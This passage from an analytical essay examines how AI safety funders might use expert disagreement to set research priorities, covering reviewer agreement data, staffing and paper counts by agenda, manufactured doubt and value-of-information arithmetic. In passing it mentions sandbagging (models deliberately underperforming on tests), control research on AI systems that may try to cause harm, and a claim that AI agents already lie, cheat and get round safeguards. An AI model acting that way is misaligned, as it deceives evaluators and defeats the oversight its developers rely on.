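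These are the proposals missing from the biomedical study. Goldstein and Kearney collected data on publications, intellectual property and market engagement. On these short-term measures, the projects that directors had rescued did as well on average as the projects with high scores.

A funder could take this as permission to back disputed proposals, but it isn't evidence that they are better, because it compares projects with low and high scores, not disputed and undisputed ones. The directors were also technical experts who had designed the programmes themselves, and they read the reviewers' comments and the applicants' replies before choosing. They seem to have preferred proposals that reviewers described as creative. Simply funding the proposals with the largest standard deviation would use none of that knowledge and might do much worse. Short-term measures also can't show whether any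 of these projects will transform the energy system, which is the agency's reason for taking risks.

Many scientists would probably side with the directors. Carson and colleagues found that biomedical researchers accepted slightly lower average scores in return for more disagreement, and that this preference was stronger for proposals closer to their own field. Specialists may be better at recognising when a dispute is a sign of an original idea, or they may just enjoy the disputes in their own field. The researchers did not favour panels split into two camps over other panels with equally varied scores.

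A funding agency could test whether such preferences lead to better science by randomly assigning applications to different scoring rules and following the results for many years. Carson and colleagues think this is probably politically impossible. Comparing individual reviewers' scores with the later success of funded projects would be cheaper, but the US National Institutes of Health, the world's largest funder of life sciences research, has refused to give researchers those scores.

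### How much of the disagreement is noise?

If reviewers would give different scores on a different day, a funder can't learn much about a proposal from their disagreement. The best evidence on this for AI safety comes from Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, a test of whether AI models can judge research proposals as experienced researchers do. To build it, they first had to find out how well the researchers agreed with each other.

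Baig and colleagues used an AI model to write 135 proposals for 45 research questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers on each question. The four first scored alone, then split into two pairs to discuss their disagreements and revise their scores. Baig and colleagues measured agreement by checking whether a researcher preferred the same proposal as the two people in the other pair, who hadn't heard that researcher's discussion.

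Before the discussion, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, when tossing a coin would give 50%. Discussion alone didn't help, much as months of debate hardly moved the forecasters in the adversarial collaboration. Agreement across the two pairs was 49% afterwards. It rose only among judgements in which researchers had strong confidence:

| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
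|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All judgements | 53% | 49% |

Only 65 of the 353 comparisons after discussion involved strong confidence, so the 68% figure is uncertain by roughly ten points either way. When Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, agreement rose to 83%, though few pairs were left. Researchers therefore disagree most when two proposals seem about equally good, which is also when a wrong choice matters least.

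The final test contains 92 pairs of proposals. For each pair, one researcher had expressed strong confidence after discussion and scored the two proposals at least two points apart. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree with these choices 77% of the time. These pairs are the clearest cases, so a funder shouldn't expect as much agreement about typical applications.

Low agreement doesn't mean that the researchers know almost nothing. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, and each judge picks it with probability q, independently of the others. Two judges then agree if both are right or both are wrong:

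agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

Agreement of 53% corresponds to judges who are right about 62% of the time, and agreement of 77% to judges who are right about 87% of the time. A funder could do reasonably well by averaging the opinions of many such judges, even if any two of them seldom agree. (The estimate is too generous if the judges share the same prejudices, because they'll then agree on wrong answers too.)

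Baig and colleagues also recorded the discussions and used AI models to sort the reasons for disagreement. In 17% of cases a researcher had misread the proposal, in 6% both found the text confusing, and in 5% it was unclear how far a proposal had to answer the question. Clearer writing and more careful reading should remove most of this combined 28%. A further 9% arose because one researcher didn't know about relevant earlier work.

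In 23% of cases, researchers had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would work in new situations or how future AI systems would behave. A study could help settle these disagreements. In another 21%, researchers weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently, which no experiment would change. The remaining 19% had other causes. If these proportions are typical, a funder who looks for large disagreements about proposals will find a testable dispute about the facts less than a quarter of the time.

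The *TASTE* results may not be typical. The researchers spent 90 minutes reading and 60 minutes discussing 15 proposals, or ten minutes on each, and one reader in a forum discussion of the paper doubted that this was enough for a considered opinion. Reviewers with more time would presumably misread proposals less often. One model had also written all of the proposals, and Baig and colleagues had filtered out weak ones, so the differences in quality may have been unusually small. Grant reviewers assess a wider range of applications, but they don't agree well either. Barnett and colleagues cite research in which scores varied more between reviewers than between proposals.

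The experts in the 2025 survey had even less time. O'Brien and colleagues told them to expect about ten minutes for each category of three to seven areas, which left only a few minutes per area. The experts also rated broad fields from short descriptions, rather than specific proposals, so some of them may have had different things in mind, as with the broad risk categories in the Delphi study. It would be worth asking some of them to rate the same areas again a few weeks later. If each expert's answers changed nearly as much as answers differ between experts, the ranking by disagreement would be mostly noise.

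### Checking the predictions

Wu and Dworkin describe a way to test reviewers' ratings of tractability. A funder asks each reviewer to estimate the probability that a project will reach a particular milestone by a particular date if funded, rather than to say whether it is promising. Once the date has passed, the funder scores the forecasts. Wu and Dworkin set up a pilot with the forecasting platform Metaculus, using proposals in the life sciences. A funder of AI safety projects could use this method to compare projects on which forecasts were far apart with the rest, and see which group made more progress for the money.

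They also explain how to split such a forecast into two parts, following the economists Chiara Franzoni and Paula Stephan:

chance of success = chance that the result is possible at all × chance that this project achieves it if it is possible

Suppose one reviewer thinks there is a 90% chance that formal proofs of safety are possible for large AI models, but only a 30% chance that a given team would produce one if they are. Another reviewer puts these chances at 30% and 90%. Both give the project a 27% chance of success, so a funder who compared only their overall forecasts would find no disagreement. But their reasons differ in a way that matters for the next grant. If the project fails, the first reviewer will mostly blame the team and may want to fund a better one, while the second will become much more doubtful that anyone can produce such a proof.

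## Are disputed research areas more neglected?

Rough counts of staff and papers don't show that disputed areas are consistently more neglected. The analysis of features and circuits inside AI models was among the most disputed areas in the 2025 survey by O'Brien and colleagues, yet it has one of the largest research communities in AI safety. Experts largely agreed about multi-agent security, which concerns groups of interacting AI systems, but only about two dozen people seem to work on the closest research agendas. Spending is harder to trace than staffing, and no study seems to have correlated it with expert disagreement in AI safety.

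### Two opposite predictions

Disagreement could cause neglect. A funder who has to justify every grant may prefer projects that nobody objects to, and a young researcher may avoid a field that half of their future reviewers consider hopeless. If so, disputed areas should have less money and fewer staff than other areas that experts rate as equally important on average.

Disagreement could also attract researchers. Supporters of a disputed method publish results, critics publish rebuttals, and both sides recruit students. A problem that everyone agrees should be solved can seem dull by comparison, so few people want to work on it. Disputed areas would then have more researchers than equally important undisputed ones.

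Both predictions may be wrong. O'Brien and colleagues worry that funders will follow the most visible labs and the prevailing research paradigms. That would leave unfashionable areas underfunded whether or not experts disagree about them.

### Do grant panels penalise disagreement?

When money is tight, averaging reviewers' scores makes it harder for divisive proposals to get funded. Averaging doesn't directly penalise a spread of scores, but a high funding line allows few low ones. Suppose ten reviewers score proposals from 1 to 5, and the funder supports those that average at least 4.5. A proposal with nine 5s and one 1 averages 4.6 and is funded. One with eight 5s and two 1s averages 4.2 and is not. If the line were 3.5, a proposal with seven 5s and three 1s would still be funded.

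Luck can work in favour of disputed proposals, though. Suppose a whole field would give a proposal 6 out of 10 on average, the funding line is 7, and the funder picks four reviewers at random. If scores across the field have a standard deviation of 1, the panel's average has a standard deviation of 0.5 and reaches 7 about 2% of the time. If the field's standard deviation is 2, the chance rises to 16%, because the panel may happen to contain mostly supporters. For a proposal that the field would rate 8, the same change lowers the chance from 98% to 84%. Most proposals in a tight competition are below the line, so averaging could let through more disputed work than undisputed work of the same quality. Linton's example leaves out this luck because its panel is balanced between two schools.

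The available evidence suggests that the fate of disputed work depends a lot on who interprets the reviewers' scores. *What Drives Paper Acceptance?* found that disagreement slightly hurt papers with borderline average scores, which a simple cut-off on the average wouldn't explain. ARPA-E's programme directors, by contrast, favoured proposals that divided reviewers. AI safety funders could lean either way.

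### How many people work on each area

The most detailed staff estimates come from Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, which covers December 2024 to November 2025. It groups work into agendas, each a set of papers with similar methods or aims, and estimates staff in full-time equivalents, so two people working half-time count as one. The table pairs seven of the survey's areas with the agendas whose descriptions come closest:

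| Survey area | Expert opinion | Mean importance (1 to 5) | Closest agenda | Estimated staff | Listed outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature and circuit analysis | Disputed | 3.43 | Reverse engineering | 100–200 | 33 |
| | | | Sparse coding | 50–100 | 44 |
| Limiting models' harmful abilities | Disputed | 3.60 | Unlearning | 10–50 | 18 |
| Verifiable and robust architectures | Disputed | 3.92 | Guaranteed-safe AI | 10–100 | 5 |
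| Evaluation methods and metrics | Agreed | 4.14 | Capability evaluations | 100+ | 34 |
| Detecting hidden abilities | Agreed | 4.38 | Sandbagging evaluations | 10–50 | 9 |
| Monitoring AI agents | Agreed | 4.67 | Control | 5–50 | 22 |
| Multi-agent security | Agreed | 4.57 | Theory for aligning multiple AIs | 10 | 12 |
| | | | Tools for aligning multiple AIs | 10–15 | 12 |

Some of these matches are loose. Sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test, is only one way an ability can stay hidden. Control research looks for ways to get useful work out of AI systems that may be trying to cause harm, and monitoring is only part of that. Many of the people who evaluate capabilities run tests rather than improve testing methods, so "100+" probably overstates the number of people working on the survey's area.

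Each group contains one crowded area and others whose staffing ranges are too wide to tell them apart. Unlearning, which removes particular knowledge from a trained model, has the same range as sandbagging evaluations. The clearest contrast goes against the idea that disagreement causes neglect. Reverse engineering, which tries to work out the algorithms inside a model, has between 4 and 10 times as many staff as the two multi-agent agendas combined. Including sparse coding, which breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can interpret, widens the gap, though some of its staff also work on reverse engineering.

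The estimates are rough because Arb Research used only public information, spent about two hours on each entry and let the same person appear under several agendas. It also left out datacentre security, and none of the survey's four disputed hardware areas has a clear counterpart among its entries. The survey's "tamper-proofing" concerns hardware, while the one agenda that aims for tamper-resistant safeguards covers models that anyone can download. Companies and governments may spend heavily on hardware security for ordinary reasons, so this gap in the estimates isn't evidence of neglect.

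Popularity might also cause disagreement, because critics have more to examine in a large field and more reason to examine it. Arb Research lists five critiques of sparse coding, including negative results from a Google DeepMind team that then made the work a lower priority. It lists no critiques of either multi-agent agenda.

### Neglected according to whom?

Experts who disagree about an area's importance will also disagree about whether a small staff means the area is neglected. Seven experts rated the importance of feature and circuit analysis. Only two sets of ratings fit the mean of 3.43 and the variance of 2.95: 5, 5, 5, 4, 2, 2, 1 and 5, 5, 4, 4, 4, 1, 1. In both, at least four experts agreed that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, and at least two disagreed. Those who agreed could reasonably want more than 200 people working on the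 area, while those who disagreed could want fewer than 50.

The seven experts' ratings for multi-agent security must have been four 5s and three 4s. All seven thought the area important, so the case that it needs more than two dozen people doesn't depend on which of them a funder trusts. This makes neglect easier to establish in areas experts agree on than in disputed ones.

### What researchers publish

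Disputed areas are also at both extremes in number of papers. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) classified 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found 2,182 on AI safety. Of the 20,160 papers from 2025, 6.4% were on safety. Interpretability (the study of how models work internally) made up 32.5% of those safety papers, or about 420, and agent foundations (the mathematical theory of goal-directed systems) made up 0.6%, or about 8. Agent foundations is probably the closest category to causal incentives, one of the survey's ten most disputed areas.

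Within interpretability, however, the experts were divided over feature and circuit analysis but agreed about validating interpretability methods, so the disputed work alone makes up far less than a third of all safety papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, used narrower labels on a collection that included 1,780 safety papers published up to July 2025. They assigned "circuit analysis" to 66 papers and "sparse autoencoders", the main tool of sparse coding, to 26. Together, these make up at most about 5% of the safety papers. A disputed area can thus look dominant or modest depending on how broadly researchers define it. Conference papers also give a poor picture of agent foundations, because theorists publish much of their work on forums.

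Research at AI companies has had gaps in both more and less disputed areas. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney and Guest, 2024) reviewed 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and identified multi-agent safety and "safety by design" as gaps. Safety by design includes formal proofs of how a system will behave, so it resembles the survey's most disputed area, while multi-agent security was among the least disputed. Disagreement therefore can't fully explain the gaps. Delaney and Guest also considered companies' incentives, which may matter more. A company can use a better test on its next model, but it can't easily replace its whole architecture with a provably safe one.

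Areas that experts agreed about weren't always well studied either. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) counted 255 papers on safety and reliability that AI companies published between January 2020 and March 2025. The papers were concentrated in alignment and in testing and evaluation, while work on the safety of AI agents was "notably absent". Experts agreed about both evaluation methods and agent monitoring, but companies had published much more on evaluation.

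Some of these gaps have since narrowed. Multi-agent safety has grown rapidly and now accounts for 9 of the core benchmarks (22%) in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), though none of the 9 yet tests how one agent's failure spreads to others. In *Beyond Component Testing* (2026), 47 of 262 papers on validating AI agents concern multi-agent systems, and most of that evidence comes from benchmarks. Both figures are shares of research on agents, so they can't be compared directly with shares of all safety research. The growth might mean that researchers follow expert consensus after a delay, or just that companies now sell products in which many agents work together.

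### Where the money goes

Funders' published totals give little information about particular areas. The *ai safety funder bulletin* lists its figures by funder, describes many of them as best guesses, and warns that some money may be counted twice because one funder gives through another. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has announced the first 60 grants of its Alignment Project and total support of £27 million, but has not broken these down by the survey's areas.

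The AI Safety Fund, which leading AI developers and philanthropists set up in late 2023 with more than $10 million, provides limited evidence on this question. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists mostly evaluations, such as tests of whether AI agents can carry out tasks that would enable large-scale harm. One grant went to the University of Toronto for a study of how AI agents in a group come to punish each other. Most of the grants therefore went to work that experts agree is promising. But the fund chose from more than 100 proposals, and without knowing what the others were about, we can't tell whether it rejected disputed work or received few proposals for it.

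O'Brien and colleagues describe dangerous-capability evaluations, tools for supervising advanced AI and multi-agent testbeds as "undercapitalized relative to risk". Their survey didn't ask about budgets, so this is their judgement. The claim seems better supported for multi-agent work than for evaluations, which already have more than 100 staff.

### How to test the link

A direct test would start with a list of research areas and collect the mean and dispersion of expert ratings, the number of staff and the amount of money for each. Two people who hadn't seen the dispersion figures should match grants and researchers to areas separately, so that nobody can choose the matches that suit a theory. The researchers could then estimate

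log(spending) = a + b × mean importance + c × dispersion + d × other factors + error

The other factors should include mean tractability, equipment cost, commercial value and the age of the field. If c is clearly negative, disputed areas receive less than equally important agreed ones, which fits the neglect prediction. If c is clearly positive, they receive more, which would support the idea that disputes attract work. A value close to zero, with a narrow margin of error, would count against both.

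Any test of whether disputed areas are more neglected must control for mean importance. All four agreed areas in the staff table have higher importance ratings than all three disputed ones, partly because of the ceiling effect. Funders who ignored disagreement and paid only for what experts consider important would therefore give disputed areas less money.

Because popularity can cause disagreement, researchers should measure disagreement first and then compare how fast areas that started with similar importance and spending grow over the next two or three years. Arb Research has published three annual reviews, but its categories change with the field. Its multi-agent section, for example, was new in 2025. Someone would have to sort the older work into fixed categories before comparing years.

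The existing survey is too small to answer this convincingly. Its 76 ranked areas give an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.32, but with so few raters per area, much of the measured dispersion is noise. If a third of the variation in dispersion between areas were real, a true correlation of −0.5 would appear as only about −0.29, and the study could easily miss it. The 29 areas left out of the ranking may also include some of the most neglected, since areas where few people work have few specialists to ask.

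Funders could run a cheaper test on their own records by comparing funded and rejected proposals whose reviewer scores had the same average but different spreads. If those with more divided scores were funded less often, the selection process would be a cause of neglect. The test would miss proposals that researchers never wrote because they expected a panel to reject them.

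## How could a funder use disagreement, and what could go wrong?

A funder could use disagreement to find questions that deserve a closer look, but should pay for a study only if its answer is likely to arrive in time and change a decision. Judging whether a study meets those conditions takes more work than finding the disagreement.

### A procedure

For each disputed risk, a funder could take five steps:

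1. Restate the question more precisely and ask the experts again.
2. Find out why they still disagree.
3. Check whether their answers fall on both sides of a decision threshold.
4. Estimate what a study would cost and how likely it is to settle the dispute.
5. Compare the study with protective work on risks that experts agree about.

Suppose one expert gives a risk a 1% chance and another gives it 40%. The funder asks again and learns that the second expert was counting accidents that would have happened without AI. Leaving these out lowers that estimate to 19%, so clarifying the question has closed more than half of the gap at almost no cost. The rest of the gap comes from the experts' disagreement about whether a certain safety method will work on more capable models, which researchers can test.

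The safeguard from the earlier examples costs 10 and averts a loss of 100, so it is worth buying if the risk is above 10%. One expert would buy it and the other wouldn't, and learning which of them is right is worth 4.5. Suppose a study costs 1 and has a 30% chance of settling the dispute, but otherwise provides no information. On average it is worth 0.3 × 4.5 = 1.35, so the funder should pay for it. At a 20% chance, it is worth only 0.9 and the funder should turn it down. The study breaks even when the chance is 1 ÷ 4.5, or about 22%.

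Few funders can reliably tell a 20% chance from a 30% chance, so this study is a close call. A funder could improve the estimate by asking both experts what result they expect and what they would conclude from it. The answer may also be worth more to the world than to one funder. If three funders face the same decision about separate safeguards, a published answer is worth 13.5, and even a 20% chance of getting it is worth 2.7. Funders who count only their own gains will fund too little research of this kind.

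A study that passes the first four steps may still be a worse use of money than protective work. Suppose experts agree that another risk has a 20% chance of causing a loss of 100, and a safeguard costing 10 would prevent that loss. Each unit spent on the safeguard prevents an expected loss of 2, compared with a return of 1.35 per unit spent on the study. A funder who can't afford both should buy the safeguard.

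Skipping the second step to save time would be a mistake. In the *TASTE* study of research proposals, only 23% of disagreements came from different expectations about the facts. If the same were true of disputes about risk, and research could settle only disputes of that kind, a funder who paid for a study of every dispute would get back an average of 0.23 × 1.35 = 0.31 for each 1 spent.

### Agreed dangers may need solutions

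When everyone agrees that a danger is serious, a remedy may do more good than another study. Health researchers often reach the same conclusion. In *Setting health research priorities using the CHNRI method*, Rudan, Yoshida and colleagues (2017) reviewed 50 exercises in which experts scored research questions. Research on a health problem's size and causes came first when the problem was poorly understood, while research on delivery often came first when experts understood the problem but treatments weren't reaching patients. Basic research did well when hardly any treatments existed and the exercise looked more than ten years ahead, as with dementia. Alignment doesn't fit these patterns neatly, because it has few proven remedies but some experts think we have much less than ten years to find them.

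However, experts who agree about a danger may disagree about the remedy. Suppose they all give a risk a 20% chance of causing a loss of 100, but half think a safeguard costing 10 would work perfectly and half think it would do nothing. Buying it costs 10 and leaves an expected loss of 10, for a total of 20, which is the same as the expected loss without it. If a trial showed whether the safeguard works, the funder would pay 10 if it does and accept the expected loss of 20 if it doesn't, for an average of 15. The trial is therefore worth 5, even though the experts agree about the danger. The objection does hold for dangers with a known remedy, where the funder should pay for the remedy.

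### The guest list

A funder can change the dispersion by inviting different people. If three quarters of a panel give one of the two estimates, 1% or 19%, instead of half, the standard deviation falls only from 9 points to 7.8, but the value of settling the dispute halves to 2.25. The study with a 30% chance of success is then worth 0.68 and no longer covers its cost. (This assumes that the funder gives every expert equal weight.)

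The Forecasting Research Institute recruited its concerned and sceptical groups because they disagreed, so the gap between them doesn't show how divided experts are in general. A funder who wants to know that should decide who is eligible before anyone answers. For *Setting research priorities for maternal, newborn and child health*, Majumdar, Keats and colleagues (2025) invited the 303 researchers they could find with at least three papers on health in Afghanistan. Outsiders can check a rule like that, but it doesn't guarantee a representative panel. Only 81 people answered, and the researchers couldn't consult the Afghan public, including the women and girls whose health was at stake. Repeating the calculation without company staff, then without safety researchers, could also help the funder see whether the decision changes.

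### Manufactured doubt

Companies sometimes pay to prolong a dispute. Strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer emerged in the 1950s, and tobacco companies' own research confirmed the harm. But according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the companies publicly emphasised uncertainty and supported research organisations that would call for more studies. One executive explained, "Doubt is our product". Energy companies behaved similarly over climate change. ExxonMobil's researchers predicted warming with 63% to 83% accuracy, while the company publicly called such projections uncertain or speculative.

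This is a serious problem for any rule that sends research money to disputed questions, because the tobacco companies wanted more research. Suppose twenty experts all rate a risk 5 out of 5. If a company replaces two of them with people who rate it 1, the mean falls only to 4.6, but the standard deviation rises from 0 to 1.2. A funder who ranks risks by standard deviation would move this one up from the bottom of the list, and might spend years studying a question that had already been answered.

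Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, describe the same "deny and delay" tactics in disputes over acid rain and the ozone layer, and worry that calls for more evidence about AI could have the same effect. They report that a prominent article in favour of evidence-based AI policy omitted company affiliations for five of its seventeen authors. The article later acknowledged that some affiliations were missing. The omission is a good reason to demand disclosure, but it doesn't show that the article is wrong.

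There is less evidence that AI companies are manufacturing doubt on the scale of the tobacco industry. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* explicitly declines to assume that AI companies have the same motives, and notes that many have called for transparency. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 public comments on 40 proposed US rules and requests for information about AI. Comments from businesses cited less evidence than other comments of the same length. Companies therefore don't seem to be overwhelming regulators with studies, at least through public comments. They could still influence which studies researchers carry out, and counting citations in comments wouldn't reveal that.

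A funder can ask panel members who pays them and check whether those with no stake in the dispute still disagree. Excluding the others altogether would be a mistake, because AI companies know more than anyone else about their own models. The funder should instead ask the companies for data and have someone independent check it. In the tobacco case, the companies' private research would have done far more to settle the question than another survey of opinion.

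### Answers that come too late

Some disputes will not be settled in time to inform the decisions that depend on them. Suppose the expert who says 19% means the total risk over ten years, and that the risk is steady. The risk is then 10% in each five-year half, because 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If a study takes five years and nothing has gone wrong by then, the remaining risk is 10% even if this expert is right. A safeguard that still costs 10 is then no better than going without, so the study's answer is worth nothing, although it would have been worth 4.5 at the start.

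Waiting is sometimes right, since early precautions may turn out to be useless. The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, which *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* uses as its starting point, calls this choice between acting on limited evidence and waiting too long an "evidence dilemma". For a funder, a study's completion date therefore matters as much as its chance of success. If no study can finish in time, the funder has to act on the pooled probability or look for a measure that makes sense on either view.

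### Disagreements that may not matter

Experts whose risk estimates are far apart sometimes favour the same action. One sceptic in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration saw no reason for policy to depend on whether the chance of 60% of humanity dying was 1% or 25%, because "both forecasts easily cross the threshold of being 'too damn high'".

Whether this sceptic is right depends on what the policy costs. Suppose a catastrophe would cause a loss of 100, and one person puts its probability at 1% while another puts it at 25%. Both should buy a complete safeguard that costs less than 1 and refuse one that costs more than 25, but they should disagree about anything in between. Basic tests of new models might be cheap enough for both, while a long halt to AI development might be worth its cost only to the person at 25%. It would therefore be useful to ask experts which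 measures they support as well as how likely they think a catastrophe is. If they support the same measures, the funder doesn't need to resolve their dispute about probabilities.

### Should anyone act on contested probabilities?

All these calculations use probabilities that nobody can check. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments shouldn't rely on such numbers. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, but human extinction has no comparable record. Scientists can estimate the risk from large asteroids by combining physics with data on thousands of small impacts, but no theory of AI progress is nearly as reliable. Forecasters therefore rely on personal judgement, which varies widely. Among AI experts in the 2022 tournament, the middle half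 of the forecasts for extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%.

A good track record wouldn't show whose judgement to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. By their calculation, showing that the other is better would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under the Brier score. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate rare dangers many times over without anyone noticing. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that many forecasters do, partly because people who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to study it.

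They are mainly concerned with governments, which have to justify restrictions to citizens who reasonably disagree. They accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers, so a charitable foundation could agree with them and still follow the five steps. The foundation could hardly avoid judging the risk, because going without the safeguard makes sense only if the risk is below 10%. The uncertainty also applies to their own recommendations. They think restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, but as one reader objected, that is hard to know if the risk is so hard to estimate. Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, also disagreed, arguing that probabilities for unique events can be useful for policy.

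Cotra (2026), in *Science and speculation*, is much more worried about AI than Narayanan and Kapoor, but has some sympathy for their position. She compares science to a court, which refuses to hear rumours even when they are informative, because strict rules protect everyone against bias. Strict rules also slow science down. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much human carbon dioxide emissions would warm the planet, about eighty years before there was anything like a scientific consensus. Cotra still thinks looser standards of evidence in policymaking would be more likely to lead to vaccine bans than to good AI regulation.

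She fears that AI is moving too fast for this process. In 2025 METR published a randomised trial in which AI tools made programmers slightly slower. When her colleagues there tried to test newer tools, the experiment broke down because participants were so reluctant to work without AI that they dropped out or changed which tasks they worked on. She still thinks researchers have "a shot" at agreeing on enough to support serious technical standards in time. AI agents already lie, cheat and get round safeguards in public, so there is plenty to study. But she doesn't say how good the chance is, and evidence about today's agents may not settle disputes about far more capable ones.

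### Belief and plausibility

Part of the trouble may come from asking for a single number. Andrew Lohn of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, proposes in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026) that experts report the evidence for a catastrophe and the evidence against it separately. In his example, we have seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. At least one side has a star, so our *belief* in rolling a star is 1/6. At least two are blank, so the *plausibility* of a star is 4/6. The gap between these figures reflects our ignorance of the other three sides. Someone who had to give a single probability might say 1/3, because one of the three visible sides has a star.

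For a catastrophe, an expert divides 100% between certainty that it will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N) and ignorance (I). Then

belief = C, plausibility = C + I, probability = C ÷ (C + N)

Lohn shows that two experts can give probabilities of 0.1% and 25% even if they have exactly the same belief:

| | Sceptic | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Certain it will happen | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| Certain it won't | 49.95% | 0.15% |
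| Ignorance | 50% | 99.8% |
| **Probability** | 0.1% | 25% |
| **Belief** | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| **Plausibility** | 50.05% | 99.85% |

If real experts answered like these two, a funder would learn that they agree about the evidence for a catastrophe but disagree about the evidence against it, which a survey of probabilities can't reveal. The funder should then study the sceptic's reasons for feeling safe. Nobody knows whether the real groups would answer this way, but finding out would take only two extra questions, about how strong the evidence is on each side.

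Belief and plausibility are less useful for making the decision itself. A belief of 0.05% and a plausibility of 99.85% lie on opposite sides of almost any threshold, so they don't show whether to buy a safeguard. Combining experts' judgments is also difficult. Suppose two experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If both leave the rest unassigned because they don't know, their combined belief is 32%. If both assign the rest to no catastrophe, it is 3% or 4.2%, depending on the rule for combining them. These rules also assume that the experts' evidence is independent, which is doubtful when they have read the same papers. Lohn acknowledges that the methods can produce strange results, and his main aim is clearer communication rather than accuracy. His two questions therefore fit best in the second step of the procedure, where the funder tries to find out why experts disagree.

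### Hedging

A funder who doesn't trust any of these estimates could split the budget. For example, 70% could go to protection against agreed dangers, 20% to disputes that pass the five steps, and 10% to questions on which experts agree only because nobody knows much. The procedure misses these last questions because it starts from disagreement. The percentages are arbitrary, though, and a fixed share for disputes could force the funder to pay for poor studies in a year without good ones, so it would be better to treat the shares as upper limits.

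A funder could also support measures that make sense to both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they call reducing uncertainty a "first-rate policy goal". Casper and colleagues favour rules that produce evidence without assuming that any particular risk is real, such as requiring developers to register advanced models and report serious incidents. They argue that limited knowledge can be a reason to delay bans on developers' activities, but is a reason to adopt reporting rules sooner. Developers may complain about the paperwork, though some already do much of this voluntarily.

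The measures everyone accepts may be too weak. Suppose two experts put the chance of losing 100 at 1% and 25%. A measure that costs 0.2 and halves the risk has a net expected value of 0.3 for the first expert and 12.3 for the second, so both support it. A measure that costs 5 and removes the risk completely is worth −4 to the first and 20 to the second. A funder who insists on agreement chooses the weaker measure and, if the second expert is right, gives up 7.7 in expected value. Cheap measures that both experts support are a sensible place to start, but the funder still needs to work out who is right.

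### Scores and agreement side by side

Health researchers already have a routine way of reporting disagreement without using it to rank research questions. In the CHNRI method, named after the Child Health and Nutrition Research Initiative, the organisers ask many experts to suggest research questions, merge the duplicates and send the list back for scoring. The standard criteria are whether research can answer the question, whether the resulting treatment would work, whether it could reach patients, how much disease it would prevent and whether it would reduce inequality. The organisers can also state at the start whether the funder wants safe or risky investments. According to *Improving equity in respiratory disease outcomes in Africa using data-driven tools*, more than 200 published studies have used the method.

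Majumdar and colleagues had experts score 56 questions against five similar criteria. A "yes" counted as 1, "undecided" as 0.5 and "no" as 0, and experts could also say they didn't know enough to judge. Each question's priority score was the average of its answers. The researchers also reported agreement, the share of experts who gave the most common answer. The top question, about what care is available for small or premature babies, scored 92% with agreement of 0.85. Across all 56 questions, agreement ranged from 0.40 to 0.85, and it tended to be lower for questions with lower scores.

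Arithmetic explains part of that pattern. To reach an average of 92%, at least 84% of the answers that count must be "yes", so a question can't rank at the top without wide agreement. The ceiling effect also applies here, and a funder who ranked these questions by disagreement would mostly reverse the list.

The method uses disagreement more modestly. An account of it quoted in *Neonatal survival in complex humanitarian emergencies* recommends using the agreement figures to show investors how controversial each question is and to focus later discussion among experts. These uses correspond to the first two steps of the procedure. Experts also judge directly whether research can answer a question, so nobody has to infer tractability from how much they disagree.

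The method's popularity doesn't prove that it picks better research. Rudan helped to invent it, but in *Ideometrics*, Rudan and Sheikh (2025) still list as a hypothesis to test that it gives more reproducible rankings than ordinary expert panels. It would be easy to adapt for AI, though, since two thirds of the first 50 exercises changed the standard criteria. A funder could add a criterion for whether answering a question would change what anyone does. An AI exercise would also have to move faster than the Afghan one, in which researchers proposed questions in 2022 and didn't start scoring them until November 2024.
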